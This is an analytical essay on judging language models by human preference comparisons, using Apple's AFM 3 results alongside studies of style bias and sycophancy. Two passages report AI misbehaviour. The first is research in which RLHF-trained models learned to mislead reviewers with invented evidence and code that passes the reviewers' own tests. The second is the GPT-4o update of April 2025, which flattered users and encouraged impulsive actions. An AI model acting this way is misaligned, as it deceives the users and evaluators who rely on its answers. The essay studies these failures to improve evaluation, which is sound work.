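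In 2025, Apple reported results for American English separately from those for English in other countries, such as Britain and Canada. The 2026 results combine them, so readers can't tell whether the new model improved as much in India as in the United States.

Apple said in June that it would publish updated evaluations and benchmarks in a technical report "later this summer". On October 25, Simon (2026) wrote in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that Apple had published no model card (a developer's description of a model) for Core Advanced. He still relied on Apple's research page and its 2025 report for what Apple had disclosed, and measured the rest on a laptop.

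That gap has already led to at least one imprecise summary. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article on the launch, says that Apple had published no benchmark results but that Core Advanced beat the previous generation in measurements of human preference. The preference results Apple described for Core Advanced are about dictation and spoken voices, so they don't show whether people prefer its written answers to those of the 2025 model.

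### What a predecessor is good for

When a company is deciding whether to replace its current model, the right comparison is between the new model and the current one, because users will get one in place of the other. A rival's model may be better than both, but that doesn't help the company choose between its own two versions.

The loss share is the most useful part of such a test. At Apple's rates, 1,000 text prompts would produce 87 losses for Cloud and 233 for Core. Someone can read all of these in a few days and look for a pattern, such as the new model ignoring word limits that the old one followed. A user who has relied on the old model for a year will notice that kind of change quickly, even if most other answers are better.

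Not every loss is a regression, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. A company can measure the effect of this variation by generating two sets of answers from the old model and having reviewers compare them. If one set lost to the other on 12% of prompts, it would not be unusual for the new model to lose to the old one on 8.7%. To find the real regressions, the company can generate several more answers from the new model to each prompt it lost. If it loses every time, the regression is probably real.

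A company can also store the predecessor, or just its answers, and compare each new candidate with the same opponent. An outside model accessed over the internet may change or disappear between tests. Apple planned to keep improving its models during the beta period, and a fixed opponent would let it track their progress.

Comparing two candidates by their leads over the same old model is imprecise because the errors in both leads combine. Suppose one candidate leads the old model by 22 points and a later one leads by 26, each with a margin of ±4.2 points. If the two tests used separate prompts, the margin on the 4-point difference is about ±6 points, so the company can't tell from these results whether the later candidate is better. It should compare the two candidates directly.

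A win over a predecessor also doesn't show which change produced it. Between 2025 and 2026, Apple changed the training data, the training methods and, for some models, the architecture. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, it also used distillation (training a model to imitate a stronger one) from Google's Gemini models. People compared the finished models, so their preferences reflect all these changes together.

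Meta's test, described earlier, was more informative here because it compared a trained version of Qwen3-4B with the same model before one additional stage of training, so the result measures the effect of that stage. The trained version had a higher win share than Core (55.7% against 45.6%), but Core had a slightly higher net preference (22.3 points against 20.5) because its comparison had many more ties. The two tests used different prompts, reviewers and rubrics, so even the net figures can't show which developer made more progress.

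### A 36% improvement on what?

Apple also collected single-sided ratings, which could in principle show how good the new models are, but reported them only as relative gains. AFM 3 Cloud scored roughly 36% higher than the 2025 server model on overall response satisfaction and 21% higher on instruction following. AFM 3 Cloud Pro, Apple's most capable server model, improved satisfaction by roughly another 10% for text.

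Apple didn't define satisfaction or give the starting score. The table shows what the two gains would mean for several starting scores, assuming that satisfaction is the percentage of answers reviewers found satisfactory and that all the ratings came from similar prompts.

| 2025 server model | AFM 3 Cloud | AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Fall in unsatisfactory answers from 2025 to AFM 3 Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
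| 40% | 54% | 60% | 24% |
| 50% | 68% | 75% | 36% |
| 60% | 82% | 90% | 54% |
| 66% | 90% | 99% | 70% |
| 70% | 95% | 105% (impossible) | 84% |

The published gains are equally consistent with the first row, where Apple's best model still fails on four answers in ten, and the fourth, where it hardly fails at all.

The last row fits the 36% gain on its own but not the further gain for Cloud Pro. No model can satisfy reviewers more than 100% of the time, so the 2025 score can't have been higher than:

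100% / (1.36 × 1.10) = 67%

On these assumptions, at least a third of the 2025 server model's answers were unsatisfactory. If satisfaction was instead an average on a scale from 1 to 5, the same calculation gives that model an average of at most 3.3. Apple's figures are therefore better evidence that the old model was weak than that the new one is good.

Relative gains tend to look smaller when the starting score is high, so a 36% gain in satisfaction may not be a bigger improvement than a 21% gain in instruction following. If instruction following started at 80%, a 21% gain would take it to about 97% and remove 84% of the failures. If satisfaction started at 50%, a 36% gain would take it to 68% and remove only 36% of the failures.

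Apple published both systems' scores for its synthetic voices. Reviewers gave the current system an average of 3.87 out of 5 and the new one 4.15. For conversational text, the averages were 3.82 and 4.24. These relative gains of about 7% and 11% look small beside 36%, but Apple considers an increase of even 0.1 points highly noticeable. Giving both scores avoids this problem and takes no more space than giving a percentage.

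### How a large lead can come from small gains

The satisfaction figures limit how much of Cloud's 56-point lead on text can come from prompts where only one of the two answers was satisfactory. This again assumes that satisfaction is a percentage, that Apple collected it on the same prompts, and that reviewers always prefer a satisfactory answer to an unsatisfactory one. A 36% gain from a starting point of at most 67% is a rise of at most 24 percentage points. That rise equals the share of prompts where only the new answer was satisfactory minus the share where only the old one was, so these prompts contribute at most 24 points to the lead.

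The other 32 points or more must come from prompts on which both answers were satisfactory or neither was. Reviewers saw a difference on those prompts, but not one that made an unsatisfactory answer satisfactory. Clearer or better organised answers are still worth having. But the satisfaction figures suggest that the old model didn't usually fail where the new one succeeded, even though the new one won 64.7% to 8.7%.

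The same reasoning limits how often the new model can have spoiled a good answer. Under those assumptions, the new model loses every prompt on which only the old answer was satisfactory, so these prompts can make up at most 8.7% of the total, the share it lost. If satisfaction rose from 50% to 68%, the new model might have fixed the answers to 18% of prompts and spoiled none, or fixed 26% and spoiled 8%. Satisfaction rises equally in both cases, but in the second, some users' requests stop working.

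Preference shares don't show how serious those failures are. An answer that loses because it is slightly wordy counts the same as one that loses because it gives a dangerous dose of medicine. If a new model gave a dangerous answer to one prompt in 200 where its predecessor gave a safe one, its loss share would rise by at most half a percentage point, and it could still win by 55 points.

A company can catch this by listing every prompt on which the new model has a major issue and the old one doesn't. It should publish how many there are, along with how many show the reverse. It may reasonably refuse to launch because of a handful of prompts on that list, however large the new model's overall lead.

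### Which predecessor?

"The 2025 model" could refer to several versions. Apple (2025) announced its models in June and updated the published charts on July 17 to reflect the model versions in its new technical report. The model on users' devices may have changed again before June 2026. A fair launch comparison uses the version people have at the time, since an older one would make the improvement look larger.

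Compression can also affect the comparison. Apple compresses its models to save memory, which can make them less accurate. In 2025, compressing the on-device model lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 67.8 to 64.4, and its score on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, from 85.1 to 82.3. Apple used the compressed version in some of that year's comparisons with outside models and marked those in its chart. Apple doesn't say in its 2026 text which version of either generation the reviewers judged. If only one of the two models was compressed, the comparison partly measures the effect of compression.

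Size may partly explain why Cloud's lead over its predecessor is much larger than Core's. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, about the same as its predecessor, so its gain came from better training or design. Apple didn't give the size of either server model, so a reader can't tell how much of Cloud's lead came from a bigger model.

The predecessor may also have been weak in some of the languages. Apple designed its 2025 models to support 15 languages, but the 2026 text comparison covers 25. English and the languages in the second and third groups add up to 15, so the remaining ten, from Arabic to Ukrainian, are probably ones the 2025 models weren't designed to support.

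If so, a win in Thai partly shows that Apple has added Thai. People in Thailand had no older Apple model in their language, so they would learn more from a comparison with an assistant they already use. In newly added languages such as Thai, Apple is deciding whether the new model is good enough to launch, rather than whether to replace an older one, as it is in French. A win over a predecessor that didn't support the language can't show that the new model is good enough.

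### How the 2025 models compared with rivals

A year earlier, Apple did compare its models with those of other developers. Reviewers judged the on-device model against small models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Google's Gemma family. They judged the server model against Meta's Llama 4 Scout, Alibaba's much larger Qwen-3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Apple also ran all of them on MMLU, on MMMLU (a multilingual version of it) and on MGSM, the multilingual mathematics test. The scores for the server model and its rivals were:

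| Model | MMLU | MMMLU | MGSM | Apple's server model in human comparisons on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's 2025 server model | 80.2 | 74.6 | 87.1 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | 84.9 | 80.2 | 90.3 | Ahead |
| Qwen-3-235B | 87.5 | 83.0 | 92.0 | Behind |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 84.0 | 90.3 | Behind |

Apple's model scored lower than Scout on all three benchmarks, but Apple's reviewers preferred its answers. Both results may be right, because the benchmarks measure correct answers to fixed questions, while the reviewers also judged requests such as rewriting and brainstorming. On images, however, the reviewers preferred Scout. A claim that a model is "better than Scout" therefore needs to specify the task and the measure.

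The on-device model did well for its size. People preferred it to the slightly larger Qwen-2.5-3B. Apple also called it "competitive" with Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, which is too vague to show which model won. In its benchmark summary, Apple says the on-device model beats Gemma-3n-E4B on MGSM, but its table gives Gemma the higher score, 77.8 against 74.9.

Press coverage focused on how far Apple trailed the leaders. The Decoder's *Apple's new AI benchmarks show its models still lag behind leaders* described both of Apple's models as well behind GPT-4o in human evaluations, and presented this as one reason for Apple's partnership with OpenAI. It also reported that Apple's server model beat Qwen-2.5-VL-32B, a model that can read images, "in less than half of test cases", while Apple reported that its model outperformed Qwen. Both can be true if many comparisons were ties. AFM 3 Cloud, for example,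 won only 37.8% of image prompts against its predecessor and was still clearly ahead.

Apple's June 2026 text includes no comparison with an outside model. The lead over the 2025 server model, which trailed GPT-4o, shows that Apple has improved, but not whether it has caught up with GPT-4o, let alone the models that have replaced it.

*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that developers of apps for Apple devices will be able to choose between AFM 3 and outside models such as Claude and Gemini. These developers need a comparison with the outside models, since a win over last year's Apple model doesn't help them choose. A comparison with Gemini would be especially useful because it would also show how much of the original model's quality survived distillation.

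### Tests by outsiders

Independent tests can supply some of the missing comparisons. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) benchmarked the server model Apple used before AFM 3. With five worked examples before each question, the model did noticeably worse than in Apple's published results. When it was given no examples but asked to reason step by step, it scored between Apple's 2024 and 2025 figures.

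The researchers suspected that differences in set-up were the main cause. Apple hadn't published how it prompted the model in its 2025 tests, so they couldn't reproduce its method. Their results show that set-up alone can change a model's score enough to look like a generation of progress, but they don't show that Apple exaggerated. In a side-by-side test, the company should give both models the same instructions, or give each the instructions that would accompany users' requests in practice.

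The researchers also found a larger gap between Apple's server model and leading models than between their own results and Apple's. The gap with leading models was wider still on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These findings agree with Apple's human comparisons from 2025 and make it more likely that AFM 3 Cloud's predecessor was fairly easy to beat.

Simon compared the newer on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, with open models on the same Mac. Apple's model came last of four on 20 mathematics problems. That is too few for a reliable ranking, but the result fits Apple's advice to app developers not to use its on-device model for basic mathematics, code or logical reasoning.

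Simon also measured memory and energy use, which reviewers can't see when they compare two answers on a screen. Just after answering a long prompt, Core Advanced and the safety software that runs beside it were using 2.0 GiB of memory, while a comparable open model used about 15 GiB. On the mathematics problems, Core Advanced used about a third as much energy as the best open model. A company choosing a model for a phone might sensibly accept a smaller lead in reviewers' preference to save memory and battery.

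### Chaining one comparison to another

Without a direct comparison, it is tempting to construct one. AFM 3 Cloud beat the 2025 server model, GPT-4o also beat it, and the sizes of the two wins might show which is stronger. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a simple way to do this. With ties dropped, a model's odds are its wins divided by its losses, and:

odds of new model beating rival = odds of new model beating old model / odds of rival beating old model

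Cloud's odds against its predecessor are 64.7 / 8.7, or 7.4 to 1. If a rival won 70% of its untied comparisons with the same predecessor, its odds would be 2.3 to 1, and the formula predicts that Cloud would beat the rival at odds of 3.2 to 1, or 76% of the time. If the rival won 90%, its odds would be 9 to 1, and Cloud would be expected to win only 45% of the time, making the rival the expected winner.

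Net preferences can't be added across generations. If two successive models each led their predecessor by 56 points, adding the leads would put the second model 112 points ahead of the original, but a net preference can't exceed 100 points.

The formula assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This can fail even when every individual reviewer is perfectly consistent. Suppose a prompt set has equal numbers of writing, factual and summary prompts, and all the reviewers rank three models like this:

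| Prompts | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | A | B | C |
| Facts | B | C | A |
| Summaries | C | A | B |

A beats B on writing and summaries, so it wins two-thirds of the time. B beats C on writing and facts, also winning two-thirds. Chaining these results gives A 4-to-1 odds of beating C, an expected win rate of 80%. But when the two are compared directly, A beats C only on writing and wins 33%.

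Real models rarely form such a circle, but they have different strengths. A model trained to write better and a rival trained mainly on mathematics might both beat the same predecessor for unrelated reasons. Their results against it would then be of little use for predicting how they would do against each other.

Chaining also requires the two tests to be alike in everything else, but Apple's 2025 comparisons with outside models covered nine languages in three groups, while those in 2026 covered 25 in four. The prompts, the reviewers and the exact version of the shared opponent may have changed too. Anyone who tries it anyway should use only the locales and categories common to both years and expect a wider margin of error than either result has alone.

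A direct test is usually better and doesn't have to be large. The company already has the prompts, the rubric, the reviewers and its new model's answers. It needs only the rival's answers and new judgements comparing the two models. Judgements on about 277 prompts are enough to detect a 60–40 split when 30% of comparisons are ties.

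## When the preferred answer is not the better one

A side-by-side comparison shows which model's answers reviewers prefer, but the preferred answers may not be better. Reviewers also respond to length, layout, confidence and agreement with the user. A new model can therefore win more often without being more accurate or useful.

### Length and formatting

In August 2024 the researchers behind Chatbot Arena tried to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, recalculated the ranking to allow for four features of each answer: its length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. They added a term for each feature to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, the formula becomes:

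log(odds that A beats B) = strength of A − strength of B + c × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The number c measures how much voters favour the longer answer. Dividing the length difference by the combined length makes 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).

Suppose a new model wins 60% of its untied comparisons with its predecessor, its answers are always twice as long as the predecessor's, and c is 0.6. The length term is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. Subtracting that from the log-odds of a 60% win rate (0.405) leaves 0.205, so the formula predicts a win rate of about 55% for answers of equal length.

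The company couldn't work out c from this test alone. If the new answers are always twice as long, the results can't show whether reviewers prefer the new model or just longer answers. Arena can separate the two because it has votes on many models whose answers vary in length. A company with only two models needs plenty of prompts on which the new answer is the same length as the old one or shorter.

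On Arena, adjusting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold text. But Li and colleagues only analysed existing votes, so they couldn't show that length itself caused the wins. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and also more likely to be right, and the adjustment would count part of that improvement as style.

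*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies the same idea to a model judge by estimating which answer the judge would choose if both were equally long. The adjustment raised the test's correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. Apple used this version to test its models that year.

In 2025 Arena extended its adjustment to cover emojis and tone. It used a language model to sort answers into five tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. After the adjustment, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell.

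Meta had customised that version for human preference without making this clear enough, according to an Arena statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Arena then added the publicly available version, released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for inspection and changed its rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a wider problem in which some developers tested models privately, reported scores selectively and had more of Arena's data than others, which helped them fit their models to its voters.

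### Confident wording

An answer's confident tone can hide its mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several models hidden instructions to write authoritatively, cautiously, simply or in complex language. The 1,500 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers rated each answer's quality from 1 to 5, another marked its errors, and a third rated its assertiveness and complexity. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

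Crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowd workers thought they contained more. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68. That doesn't prove that confidence raised the quality scores, since good answers may also sound more confident.

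In a separate experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the user's text lowered it much less. The researchers also showed some answers beside the wrong prompt. Crowd workers marked those answers as less factual, although the claims in them were just as true, so a bad overall impression had affected a rating that should have been independent of it.

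Wu and Aji found a similar problem in *Style Over Substance* (2025), using deliberately flawed answers. Evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

Hosking and colleagues recruited only native English speakers, so a company shouldn't assume that the bias is equally strong in every locale.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when that is wrong or unhelpful. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its causes in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from the labels.

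Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers chose between an answer that corrected the user, with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. These crowd workers didn't hold the mistaken beliefs, so users who did might have chosen the agreeing answer more often.

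Sharma and colleagues ran the same test on the model Anthropic had trained to predict preferences for Claude 2. The model scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction included an explanation, the agreeable answer usually lost, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong, and the analysis of the 15,000 pairs didn't separate those cases from the rest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated them for three sets of human preferences in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. A language model labelled the users' claims and rated how far each answer agreed with them. The table shows how often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

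| Users' claims | Anthropic's crowd workers | Chatbot Arena voters | Community Alignment annotators in five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Disputed moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Wrong moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak and comes partly from cases where the user was right, which is evidence against the idea that people simply like flattery. But when the user was wrong about a moral or personal question, Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement. The three datasets differ in their prompts, instructions and participants, so comparing them can't show which of these caused the difference.

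Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. Reviewers who see only a prompt and two answers won't encounter this effect, so a company whose assistant remembers its users should include such profiles in some of its tests.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

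These biases matter more once a developer trains a model to win people's approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program.

The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question, though the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

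Training raised approval but barely changed how often the models were right. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training signal | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong answers that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, with preferences from Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, with ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
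| Programs, with two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including quotations and statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the untrained model's program failed the reviewer's own tests.

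A later check casts doubt on the size of the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the arguments during training wasn't given the passage at all. A model trained this way could learn to write convincing arguments but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

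When Chandna and colleagues reran the Arena version with a newer model, the full passages and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions, and they accept that training on approval can teach models to mislead. The original experiment is therefore best read as a warning about training with judges who can't check the source, and its figures probably overstate what happens in a well-run system.

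### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A clearer example is the update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

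Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use stored prompts, and A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. The offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among the measures in such A/B tests. The A/B results suggested that users liked the update.

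Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of the testers explicitly flagged it, and OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for it. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' vague warning and launched the model.

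The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt late that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up data had probably made the problem worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A single flattering answer can be pleasant, but a user who gets one every day may come to distrust the praise or, worse, rely on it. Reviewers who compare one pair of answers at a time can't observe this effect.

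OpenAI then changed its launch process. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give expert testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of each update. OpenAI published no figures from the A/B tests, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users had preferred the update. But judging by its account, the tests may have measured people's preferences correctly and still led to the wrong decision.

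### When the same criteria train and judge a model

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to test it. If users rate flattering answers higher, training on those ratings makes a model more flattering, and testing with the same ratings makes the change look like an improvement.

Apple's 2024 report describes a similar overlap. Apple used its annotators' comparisons and single-sided ratings to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Several of Apple's models then wrote answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. Apple trained its next models on those answers, then repeated the process with fresh comparisons. The final on-device model was trained on more than a million such answers.

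Apple then had human graders compare the finished models with competitors, using guidelines for both single-sided ratings and side-by-side preferences. Apple says it emphasised instruction following in both the training data and the human evaluation. It doesn't say whether the same people worked on both, but the criteria clearly overlapped.

Some overlap between training and evaluation is sensible, because a company should train its models to do what it will test. The danger is errors that both the training raters and the evaluation reviewers miss. Suppose the old model makes errors that reviewers notice in 10% of its answers and errors they miss in another 5%. After training, the new model makes errors they notice in 2% and errors they miss in 13%. Both models are wrong 15% of the time, but reviewers see errors fall from 10% to 2%, so the new model wins comfortably.

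New prompts don't solve this, because the annotators still miss the same things. Comparing a model with its predecessor may make the problem worse, since the new model has usually had more training on the company's criteria. Fresh comparisons help if annotators notice new ways a model makes its answers look better than they are and mark those answers down. Apple also used mathematics benchmarks with fixed answers, where persuasive wording doesn't raise the score.

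*From Lists to Emojis* (2025) reports that biasing less than 1% of the training data towards a format was enough to produce a significant bias. A company should therefore keep at least one important measure out of training and collect it with different people and instructions.

### Apple's notification summaries

Reviewers can also judge a model fairly and still miss the errors that matter most. In 2024, Apple's graders rated 74.9% of its notification summaries good and 10.0% poor. The best of the three outside models had 60.9% rated good, and none had fewer than 12.9% rated poor. The test set included single notifications and stacks of several, as on a real phone.

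Apple released the feature that autumn. In December 2024, the BBC complained that a summary of its news alerts falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. An earlier summary of *New York Times* alerts falsely reported the arrest of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. After more false headlines, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025.

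The graders' results were consistent with these failures. They rated 10% of the summaries poor, so if the test set matched real use, someone who received 50 summaries a day would see about five poor ones. But that figure gives a clumsy summary the same weight as a false report of a death. The false headlines also harmed the people they described and the news organisations whose names appeared beside them, and the ratings didn't cover that harm.

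An error rate from a test set is useful for comparing how often models make common mistakes, but much less useful for rare ones. If one summary in 10,000 contains a severe error, a test of 1,000 summaries has only about a 10% chance of including at least one. The test would need about 30,000 summaries for a 95% chance.

Finding no severe errors in 1,000 random summaries is consistent with a true rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, the usual 95% limit. At that rate, a service that produced 10 million summaries a day would make about 30,000 severe errors. In news alerts, unlike most notifications, a single wrong word can create a false public claim about a real person.

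### What the remedies fix and what they leave

The most direct remedy for hidden factual errors is to check claims against sources. Adding a truthfulness rating to the form isn't enough. Wu and Aji found that scoring each dimension separately made model judges better at assessing factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve crowd workers' assessments. Having a specialist check the facts, as suggested earlier, is safer, but the specialist should see a plain list of claims rather than the answers themselves, so that layout and a confident tone can't sway the check. Sources can't settle some questions, such as whether advice is wise, and checking claims won't catch an answer that flatters the user without saying anything false.

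Expert reviewers can find mistakes that others miss, and OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that didn't show up in its numbers. But experts still need time to check answers. The programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could run the code and still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. A company also needs to decide before the test how much weight to give an expert's objection. If experts can only advise, favourable win rates will often outweigh their objections.

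Model judges are a poor substitute for human raters here. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that they weight style more heavily than factual accuracy and safety.

Adjusting for style shows how much of a lead may come from length and formatting. The ranking in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also adjusts for how long answers take to load. These adjustments don't detect factual errors, and they can discount real improvements along with padding. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which an editor rewrites a random sample of answer pairs so that both answers have the same length and layout, and new reviewers compare them. If the lead disappears, it probably came from presentation. The editor can change the content by accident, so someone else should compare each rewritten answer with the original.

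Sycophancy needs a separate test that doesn't rely on people saying which answer they prefer. Sharma and colleagues asked models for feedback on the same poem or argument, with the user claiming either to like it or to dislike it. Feedback that becomes warmer or harsher to match the user's opinion is a sign of sycophancy. The method also works for factual questions, where accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer. It works less well for personal problems, because a considerate friend would also respond to how the user feels.

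The company should count every severe error separately and add prompts designed to cause such errors. For news summaries, these prompts would include alerts about deaths, arrests and election results, and stacks of unrelated stories. Because the prompts are deliberately difficult, they show how a model fails but not how often it will fail in normal use. The company still needs to check a random sample after launch and give outsiders, such as publishers, a quick way to report errors.

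The best evidence of usefulness comes from what people achieve with a model. A company could give people a practical task, such as working out the deadline for returning a coat, assign each person to the old or new model at random, and count how many get it right. Confident or flattering answers would improve a model's result only if they helped people succeed. Detecting a rise in success from 70% to 75% with 80% power would take about 1,250 people per model, and few companies could run a test that large in every locale. The test also works only for tasks with a clear result. A company would have to follow people for months to learn whether prolonged agreeable advice leaves them better off.
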